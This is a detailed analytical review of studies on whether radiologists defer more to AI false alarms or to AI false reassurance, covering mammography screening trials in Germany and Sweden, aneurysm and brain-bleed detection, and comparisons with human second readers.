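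This ambiguity arises because the study defines an AI error by comparing the AI's output with the truth, but the direction of the AI's influence depends on what the reader already thought. A mark scored 35 is too high for a healthy woman but may be lower than the reader's own suspicion. To separate the two, the researchers would need to report results by score. If readers recalled fewer women after marks scored 10 to 40 but more after marks scored 80 or above, they would be deferring to false alarms just as they defer to missing marks.

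#### Choosing cases by the AI's errors

The selection of cases also meant that false reassurance could do more harm than false marks. Without AI, the median reader recalled 10 of the 14 women whose cancers the software had missed, so an unmarked image could overturn 10 correct decisions. The same reader correctly cleared only 3 of the 14 healthy women whose images the software had marked, so false marks could overturn only three. Healthy tissue that software mistakes for cancer often misleads people too, and these readers had misjudged it before they saw any marks.

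But a high starting rate doesn't prevent a further rise. In the chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, a wrong "Abnormal" verdict raised the rate of needless CT scans from about 50% to 86%. A plain verdict may be harder to dismiss than a mark with a low score, and a CT scan is easy to justify for a smoker. Still, the two studies' results on false alarms point in opposite directions, so neither can be generalized to all detection software.

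The selection also made the AI useless to these readers. It marked 65% of the cancers and 70% of the healthy women, so neither a mark nor its absence helped them tell who had cancer. Marks would be much more informative in ordinary use. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* applied the same threshold of 10 to AI readings of women who had already had breast cancer once. The software flagged 60% of those with a new cancer and 6% of those without. A mark therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by almost 10, while the absence of one only roughly halves them, so an ideal reader would respond much more strongly to marks. If radiologists who used such software relied more on the absence of a mark than on its presence, that would be a real and harmful bias.

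The p-values come from a test that compares the ten readers' scores between rounds, so they don't show how readers would respond to a different set of 14 cancers. The researchers also did not report a test of the difference between the two changes. Taib and colleagues call it a pilot study, according to AuntMinnie, and Hall lists the limitations they acknowledge: few healthy women without marks, a single vendor, and readers who had little experience with AI.

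The advice to vendors depends on the false-alarm result, which is the weaker half of the evidence. If readers dismissed false marks because the scores were low, or because they were recalling fewer women anyway, they might not dismiss the extra false marks that appear when a vendor lowers the threshold to catch more cancers. The researchers also warn against adding marks because mammograms with more marks took longer to read, with a median of 34 seconds for those with four or more marks and 25 seconds for those with none.

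### Where the readers looked

Eye tracking might show whether readers missed the cancers because they searched less. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eyes on a point) per second with AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). On the false alarms, fixations lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without it (p < 0.01).

Accounts of the study disagree about which kind of error readers looked at more briefly. The researchers' abstract links the shorter fixations to false alarms, as does a sentence from the Radiology paper, quoted by Hall, that describes "a quicker, more superficial review" of false marks. AuntMinnie links them to missed cancers. So does Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, which concludes that readers looked both less often and more briefly at the cancers. The researchers' account should take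 precedence. Linking the shorter fixations to missed cancers attributes all the signs of hasty looking to false reassurance, although readers looked slightly less at both kinds of error.

Both changes are also tiny. Over 25 seconds, a drop from 0.47 to 0.44 fixations per second is less than one fixation, yet the median reader went from recalling 10 of the 14 women with cancer to five or six. Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected lesions to reduced search effort, but readers with a slightly lower rate could just as well have seen the lesions and changed their minds about them. The rate is averaged over the whole image, so it doesn't show whether a reader ever looked at the cancer.

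Hall also quotes the researchers as finding that search changed only when the AI was wrong. This is puzzling, because readers couldn't tell which outputs were wrong. An unmarked mammogram should therefore reduce their search whether or not the AI has missed a cancer. The study had only six healthy unmarked mammograms, so it would probably have missed a reduction of this size.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, 2025) is a useful comparison because its test set did not consist largely of AI errors. Twelve radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without AI that scored suspicious regions from 1 to 100. The researchers measured coverage, the share of the breast near at least one fixation.

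| Measure | Without AI | With AI | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the breast covered | 11.1% | 9.5% | 0.004 |
| Time looking at the lesion | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | 0.006 |
| Time until first look at the lesion | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | 0.13 |
| Total reading time | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | 0.33 |
| Sensitivity | 81.7% | 87.2% | 0.06 |
| Specificity | 89.0% | 91.1% | 0.46 |

The radiologists looked at about a seventh less of the breast and spent more of their time on the lesion. Their overall ability to separate cancers from healthy breasts improved significantly, so a narrower search evidently does no harm on average when the AI usually marks the right place. It is dangerous when the cancer lies outside the marked area, but the abstract doesn't report sensitivity separately for cancers that the AI missed. The study therefore supports the first step of the search account, that AI output narrows the search, but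 doesn't show that radiologists miss cancers as a result.

HealthManagement's *Sharper screening AI boosts radiologist accuracy and focus* reports that sensitivity tended to rise for examinations the AI rated as very high risk, and specificity for those it rated as low risk. Radiologists seem to have followed the AI in both directions, with no obvious preference for either, although these were only trends and the AI was presumably right most of the time.

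Gommers and colleagues are testing whether to show the AI output as soon as a case opens or only on request, according to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*. If early marks narrow readers' search, readers should search more widely when the marks appear later. Researchers will also need to track readers' eye movements on images with false marks. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study in which three radiologists read chest X-rays, included false marks but limited its main analysis to images with correct ones.

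### Fractures, and errors without a direction

Some studies collect data that could show directional bias but don't report the results by direction. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on X-rays of arms and hands. Each participant saw three examinations chosen at random from 21. They first judged the images alone, then saw a heatmap from the AI, and finally saw its verdict on whether there was an abnormality, with a confidence percentage. The AI was a working model that got nine of the 21 examinations wrong.

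The researchers report accuracy by whether the AI was right or wrong, and separately by whether the examination showed an abnormality. They don't break accuracy down by both at once, so readers can't tell from the published figures whether participants followed false reassurances or false alarms more. The results for decision switching don't settle this either, because the researchers report whether participants switched to a right or wrong answer, but not whether they switched to "abnormal" or "normal".

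The closest the paper comes is this comparison of accuracy before any AI output and after the verdict:

| | Abnormal examinations | Normal examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 63.3% to 59.9% | 39.9% to 50.0% |
| Qualified radiographers | 68.4% to 84.8% | 49.2% to 49.9% |

The students called fewer examinations abnormal after seeing the AI's output, whether or not an abnormality was present. The qualified radiographers called more examinations abnormal, mainly those that were abnormal, so their accuracy on these improved. The random draw may have given the groups different examinations, and the qualified radiographers gave only 40 final answers on abnormal ones, so these results are weak evidence that beginners lean toward false reassurance and professionals toward false alarms. Many participants also read the X-rays on a phone.

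The AI may also have made its false-negative errors with higher confidence than its false-positive ones. In the paper's example of each, it called an abnormal examination normal with 99.3% confidence and a normal one abnormal with 65.2%. If that gap was typical, participants had a stronger reason to accept the false negatives, regardless of any preference of their own.

Errors did shift in one direction after participants saw the heatmap but before they saw the verdict. Accuracy on abnormal examinations fell from 65.9% to 57.6% (p = 0.015), while accuracy on normal ones barely changed. The heatmap did not indicate whether disease was present, yet it led some participants to withdraw a correct finding. They may have dismissed a fracture because the heatmap highlighted another part of the bone, much as readers of mammograms may dismiss a spot that the software has not marked.

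### False alarms on brain scans

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this confusion by testing only one direction. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in brain arteries, on 20 scans from a practice that routinely used the software. Ten scans had at least one false mark, usually on a looping vessel or the slightly widened base of a branch. The other ten had only correct marks.

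Every radiologist read half of the scans with AI and half without it in one session, then swapped the halves in a second session at least four weeks later. This design was stronger than a fixed order of rounds because improvement from practice could not be mistaken for an effect of the software. Other features of the study encouraged the radiologists to defer to the AI. They first saw five examples in which the AI was right, which the researchers included to build trust, and they had to examine the AI's marks before the original scan.

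The readers rated each stretch of artery on a four-point scale from "certainly not present" to "certainly present". At the places that the AI wrongly marked, the share of "certainly not present" ratings fell from 63.3% to 23.3% among the three inexperienced readers, who were residents with at most a year in neuroradiology. It did not change among the very experienced readers. Most of the ratings that rose had been "certainly not present", so the marks also changed ratings that readers had not been in doubt about.

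Much of this movement was partial, but it still changed which follow-up tests the residents recommended. With AI, they recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 false marks, compared with 9 without it, while the number of invasive angiograms they recommended stayed at one. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "present" or "absent", which hides partial movement, the residents' specificity fell from 81% to 66%, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.20).

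The same residents found 69% of real aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. More experienced readers found nearly all of them without the AI, so they had less reason to rely on its marks.

The study did not test how readers respond when the software misses an aneurysm, but their comments suggest that such misses could be more dangerous than false marks. Many readers assumed that a commercial product must have been tuned for high sensitivity, and they worried little about aneurysms it might miss. That attitude is mostly sound at the paper's assumed prevalence of 2%, with 91.2% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity. Only about one in 470 patients without marks would have an aneurysm, while about nine in ten patients with marks would not. (The paper gives the share of marks that are real as 11.3%, but that is the ratio of true marks to false ones; the share is 10.1%.) But published estimates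 of such software's sensitivity per aneurysm go as low as 67%, and a reader who assumes high sensitivity has no way of noticing a worse product. The researchers think it conceivable that AI misses would lead to more missed aneurysms.

The readers had a different concern about false alarms. Two radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a mark for legal reasons even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Another said that a marked scan unsettles the referring doctor, so the radiologist has to justify any disagreement. The very experienced readers' answers show no sign of this pressure. They recommended an MRI for eight of the false marks when reading without AI and for six when reading with it. But some of the more experienced readers said they might recommend the follow-up anyway in practice.

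## Evidence from routine practice

Screening programmes and hospitals that use AI record what the software displayed and what the radiologist decided, and they sometimes learn whether the patient had the disease. Unlike data from reader studies, these records come from decisions that affected patients, and disease is as rare in them as it normally is. Override rates, the shares of positive and negative AI outputs that radiologists did not follow, are a poor guide to deference, although they are the obvious measure to calculate from these records.

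### Why override rates mislead

In screening, most of the AI's positive outputs are false and nearly all of its negative outputs are correct, so radiologists would override far more positive outputs than negative ones even if they ignored the AI.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a German study in which software classified every mammogram but radiologists could choose a viewer that did not display its results. In the group where neither radiologist used the AI viewer, the software classified the mammograms of 107,164 women as normal. The radiologists recalled 1,162 of these women, so they agreed with 98.9% of the normal results without seeing them. An auditor who saw only that percentage might mistake this agreement for almost complete trust in the software.

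The auditor also needs to know which AI outputs were wrong. The radiologist's decision affects how soon the auditor can find this out, because usually only recalled women have further tests.

| AI output | Radiologist's decision | When an error comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Recall | Within weeks, at the work-up |
| Positive | No recall | Months or years later, if at all |
| Negative | Recall | Within weeks, at the work-up |
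| Negative | No recall | Months or years later, if at all |

Soon after screening, auditors can count the false alarms that radiologists accepted, but hardly any of the false reassurances they accepted. An audit at that point would make radiologists seem to defer mainly to false alarms, whereas raw override rates make them seem to do the opposite. The early audit also makes radiologists who dismiss alerts look better than they should, because nobody yet knows which of the dismissed alerts were correct.

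Some audits don't check the scans that both clinicians and AI read as negative. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms for detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), two radiologists and three programs assessed 3,902 emergency brain scans. All five found no bleeding on 3,517 of them, and only the other 385 went to adjudication, so a bleed that all five missed would have counted as a correct negative. Eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed were found because at least one program flagged them.

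Longer follow-up helps, but a cancer that appears two years after an all-clear may not have been visible on the mammogram, or the radiologist might have missed it even without AI. Researchers therefore need a comparison group in which the software analysed the images but the radiologists did not see the results.

### Computer-aided detection in American clinics

The first large studies of deployed software had no such group. The FDA approved CAD for mammography in 1998, and by 2008 American clinics used it for 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

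*Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton, Taplin and colleagues, 2007) found that radiologists in community clinics between 1998 and 2002 read less accurately overall with computer-aided detection (CAD). *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues), the first report from the MASAI trial, found that detection of in situ cancers, which have not yet invaded surrounding tissue, rose by 34% with no matching rise in invasive cancers. The 34% rise could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

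*Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* also describes a 2011 study in which CAD raised recall rates and so lowered specificity, with no gain in sensitivity. Deference to false marks would produce this pattern, but overall rates don't show whether the extra recalls were for spots the software had marked. They could also hide cancers that radiologists missed because the software left them unmarked, if its marks helped radiologists find as many others.

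Lång and colleagues cite *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) among the evidence that conventional computer-aided detection (CAD) was not worth using in screening. Comparing the same radiologists with and without CAD would remove differences in skill, but it would separate the two directions only if researchers also knew which cancers the software had marked.

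### "Normal" tags and late alerts in Germany

PRAIM can separate the two directions better because the software analysed the control group's mammograms too. The study covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, a consensus conference decided whether to recall the woman. A mammogram belonged to the AI group if at least one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer.

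The viewer influenced radiologists in two ways. It tagged the least suspicious mammograms "normal" in the worklist before anyone read them. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these unsuspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area outlined, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

#### Responses to the alerts

Radiologists in the AI group saw the alert for 2,233 women and accepted it for 1,077 of them, or 48%. Of these women, 541 were recalled and 204 had cancer. Each alert followed a recorded negative reading, so the acceptance rate measures how often radiologists changed their minds after seeing one.

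It's harder to say how many of the accepted alerts were false. Apart from the alerts for the 204 women with cancer, radiologists saw 2,029 alerts and accepted 873 (43%), but only 337 of the 2,029 women (17%) were recalled. Individual radiologists therefore accepted apparent false alarms fairly often, and the consensus conference kept most of these from leading to a recall.

It is even less certain whether radiologists were right to reject 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues note that finding out will take two to three years of follow-up. If 5% of the women with rejected alerts had cancer, for example, radiologists would have rejected 58 correct alerts, more than a fifth of all the correct ones they saw.

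#### Responses to the "normal" tags

No equivalent alert appeared when a radiologist suspected cancer on a mammogram tagged "normal", so there is no acceptance rate for such cases. The control group allows an indirect comparison. The table covers only mammograms that the software classified as normal, and its rates were calculated from the study's raw counts.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
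| Mammograms classified as normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Biopsied, per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found, per 10,000 | 1.3 (20 cancers) | 2.3 (25 cancers) |

If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers at the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 among these women instead of 20. A shortfall of this kind would be expected if the tag had led radiologists to overlook cancers that the software had missed, as the absence of marks seems to have done in the laboratory experiment by Taib and colleagues. But the numbers are small, and a rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 0.3 to 1.0, so chance is a plausible explanation.

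Radiologists' choice of viewer could also have produced the difference. The tags were already visible in the AI viewer's worklist, and some radiologists read all the "normal" mammograms there before switching to another viewer for the rest. Other viewers had better tools for examining suspicious findings, such as one for enlarging all four images at once. A radiologist who noticed something suspicious on a "normal" mammogram might therefore have switched viewers before reporting it, which could have moved any cancer found into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted their main results for this kind of selection, but the counts in the table are unadjusted.

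Simple deference doesn't explain the recalls either. The AI group recalled slightly more of the women with "normal" mammograms, although Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may make radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. If the tag caused misses, it must have done so without making radiologists more reluctant to recall in general.

Radiologists read mammograms tagged "normal" in a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. The tag may have led them to search less, or the tagged images may simply have been easier to read. Reading times in the control group would have shown which explanation was right, but the researchers could not measure them.

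The study's overall results could not have shown a loss of this size. After adjustment, the AI group's cancer detection rate was 17.6% higher than the control group's, a gain of about one cancer per 1,000 women. Sixteen missed cancers among the 260,739 women in the AI group would be a loss of 0.06 per 1,000, which the cancers found through the safety net would easily offset.

The work-up also gives radiologists one-sided feedback about the tag. Of the 1,905 women in the AI group whom they recalled despite a "normal" tag, about 1% had cancer, compared with 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert. A radiologist who follows up these recalls will learn that overruling a "normal" tag rarely finds cancer and that accepting an alert often does. Both are true on average, but the recalls would not include a cancer that the radiologist missed because of the tag.

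### Recall by risk score in Sweden

The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support, so radiologists could not steer suspicious cases into one group. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram with a score of 10, and one read each of the others. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists viewed after a first reading without the marks.

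For the first 80,033 women, Lång and colleagues published recalls by score. The table shows the results for the women who had AI-supported screening.

| Risk score | Women | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 259 (0.9%) | 6 | 2% |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 181 (2.8%) | 30 | 17% |
| 10, except the highest scores | 2,385 | 227 (9.5%) | 72 | 32% |
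| Highest scores (about 1% of women) | 490 | 189 (38.6%) | 136 | 72% |

The radiologists didn't automatically follow the software's strongest warnings. They were told to recall every woman in the software's highest-risk group unless the finding was an obvious false positive, but they recalled fewer than four in ten. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports almost the same proportion, 38.9%, for the full trial.

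The published recall figures do not show whether the clinicians were right to dismiss the AI's warnings about the 301 women they did not recall. The figures would be the same if 10% of those women had cancer, meaning the clinicians dismissed 30 correct warnings, or if none did and every dismissal was correct.

The low scores are even harder to interpret. Radiologists recalled 0.9% of the women who scored 1 to 7, some of them for symptoms such as a lump. To tell whether the low scores made radiologists less willing to recall, we would need to know how often they recalled similar women without seeing a score, but the researchers did not run the software on the control group during the trial.

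#### What the totals can hide

Lång and colleagues wanted the AI's scores to influence radiologists, and expected low scores to reduce needless recalls and high scores to reduce missed cancers. They concluded that the AI did not seem to have caused harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate had not changed.

An unchanged false-positive rate is weak support for that conclusion. The full trial had 772 false positives with AI and 765 without it. The totals would look the same if radiologists had accepted 200 extra false alarms among women with high scores and avoided about 200 needless recalls among women with low scores. The false-positive rate also doesn't measure any cancers that radiologists missed because of false reassurance.

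Interval cancers are better evidence about missed cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. This is good evidence that AI-supported screening as a whole did not cause a large increase in missed cancers.

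The lower rate of interval cancers with AI doesn't rule out deference to false reassurance. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it. The software could have prevented 11 and caused none, or prevented 31 and caused 20. Women are better off on balance in either case, but in the second, changing how the software presents low scores might spare more of them an interval cancer.

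Radiologists found more cancers overall with AI, but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 with AI and 40 without it). These tumours can be subtle on a mammogram, so a low AI score might be especially persuasive. Hernström and colleagues consider whether the software tends to score them low, but note that an earlier study does not support this. The difference is also well within the range of chance (ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 1.23).

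Lång told AuntMinnie, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is now running the software on the control group's mammograms. The aim is to test whether AI reduced false positives among low-risk examinations and false negatives among high-risk ones. Mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 had one reader in the AI group and two in the control group. If the AI group recalled fewer women with low scores, the cause could be the missing second reader instead of the score. Mammograms with scores of 10 had two readers in both groups, so the effect of the AI should be easier to isolate.

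The increase in cancer detection grew during the trial, from 20% among the first 80,033 women to 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have come to trust the AI more because the work-up kept confirming its warnings. Any such growth in trust would apply mainly to high scores.

### AI and colleagues at the consensus meeting

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, compared how radiologists treated warnings from AI and from colleagues. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a warning from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* gives the results for nearly 55,000 women.

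| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled after discussion | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| Both radiologists, but not AI | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% |
| AI and both radiologists | 82.6% | 34.2% |

The consensus panels recalled women flagged by one radiologist three times as often as women flagged by AI alone, but among the women recalled, those flagged by AI alone were much more likely to have cancer. Karin Dembrower and her colleagues, who ran the study, suggest that radiologists relied less on the AI and may have recalled too few of the women it flagged.

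The panels do not seem to have deferred much to the AI's negative results either. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the AI did not, the panels recalled more than half of the women, and only one in 40 of those recalled had cancer. The panels apparently gave their colleagues' opinions more weight than the AI's, whether or not the AI had flagged the mammogram.

The percentages cover only recalled women, so they can't show how many cancers the panels dismissed. The researchers acknowledge that signs of cancer may be harder for radiologists to see on mammograms that only the AI flagged. In that case, recall would be low because the panels saw less evidence of cancer, even if they trusted the software. Follow-up for interval cancers will help show whether the panels dismissed too many AI warnings.

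### Disagreements over brain bleeds

An expert can often check a disputed bleed on an emergency brain scan soon afterward, so audits don't require years of follow-up, as they can in cancer screening. Several recent audits count AI misses and AI false alarms separately. These counts measure deference to the AI only if radiologists saw its output before they wrote their reports.

*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on CT Scans* (2025) comes closest to showing separately how often radiologists accept an AI's misses and its false alarms. The software missed 11 bleeds and raised 46 false alarms. The final radiology reports contained three errors, all on scans where the AI's output was correct, so they repeated none of the AI's 57 errors. If the radiologists saw the AI's output, they rejected every miss and every false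 alarm. But with so few cases, the true rates of acceptance could still be as high as about 28% for misses and 8% for false alarms.

Shared errors would not prove deference either. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (2026), residents missed 12 bleeds; the AI flagged six of these and missed the other six. Seven of the 12 were small bleeds on the surface of the brain, which are easy to overlook, so a resident and a program could both miss one independently. The AI also raised 101 false alarms, many of them over thickened membranes, dense tumours or calcifications.

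Total error rates are less informative still. *AI-assisted hemorrhage detection following endovascular stroke treatment* (2026) covers 495 scans, of which 197 showed bleeding.

| | Bleeds missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 8 of 197 (4.1%) | 46 of 298 (15.4%) |
| Routine radiology reports | 16 of 197 (8.1%) | 11 of 298 (3.7%) |

The reports contained 11 false positives, so they repeated at most 24% of the AI's false alarms. They could have repeated anywhere from none to all eight of its misses. The totals therefore limit how much radiologists could have deferred to false alarms, but not how much they could have deferred to false reassurance. A table of the reports' errors on the scans that the AI got wrong would show how many errors they shared.

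### How radiologists respond to another reader

Breast screening programmes had a similar problem long before AI, because the second reader can often see what the first decided. In *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023) studied 83,265 sets of mammograms from the Aberdeen service. Second readers began without the first reader's opinion but could choose to look at it.

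Second readers agreed more with first readers who had more experience than they did, and less with those who had less. Similarly, beginners deferred more to AI in several experiments. But the system did not record when second readers looked at the first opinion, so some of the agreement may have come from independent readings. The researchers also measured agreement with kappa, which combines agreement to recall with agreement not to. Their results therefore don't show whether a colleague's opinion influenced second readers more toward recall or against it.

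*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) reported the two directions separately. The study used records of 1,119,191 women from 43 English screening centres, some of which hid the first reader's decision from the second. The table shows the study's modelled estimates of how often the second reader recalled women attending their first screening.

| First reader's decision | Second reader could see it | Second reader could not see it |
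|---|---|---|
| Recall | 74.7% | 69.8% |
| No recall | 2.32% | 2.33% |

Seeing a colleague's recall made second readers more likely to recall, but seeing a colleague's all-clear had no visible effect. The much lower starting rate in the second row doesn't explain this difference. In the first row, the odds of recall rose 1.28-fold. If the odds in the second row had fallen by the same factor, the recall rate would have dropped from 2.33% to about 1.8%, below the 95% interval for the observed rate (2.15% to 2.50%).

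This is an asymmetry toward false alarms, although centres were not randomly assigned to hide the first reader's decision. First readers, who had no earlier opinion to follow, also recalled slightly more women at centres where the second reader could see their decision. Those centres may have been more willing to recall women in general, which could have hidden a small reassuring effect of seeing a first reader's decision not to recall.

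A Dutch study by Klompenhouwer and colleagues, summarised by Cooper and colleagues, suggests a bias in the opposite direction. The screening programme recalled every woman whom either reader flagged. When second readers could see the first reader's decision, the recall rate was 2.9% and sensitivity was 75.5%, compared with 3.3% and 83.1% when they could not. Copying a first reader's recall could not lower the recall rate, because the programme would recall that woman anyway. If the groups were otherwise comparable, second readers who saw the first decision must have flagged fewer of the women the first reader had not flagged, and missed cancers as a result.

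The rules for disagreements may explain the difference. In England, when a second reader flagged a woman whom a colleague had cleared, her case went to arbitration, where others shared the decision. In the Dutch programme, the second reader's flag alone would have led to a recall, so that reader may have hesitated to overrule a colleague. A radiologist who disagrees with an AI's all-clear could face either situation, depending on the clinic's workflow.
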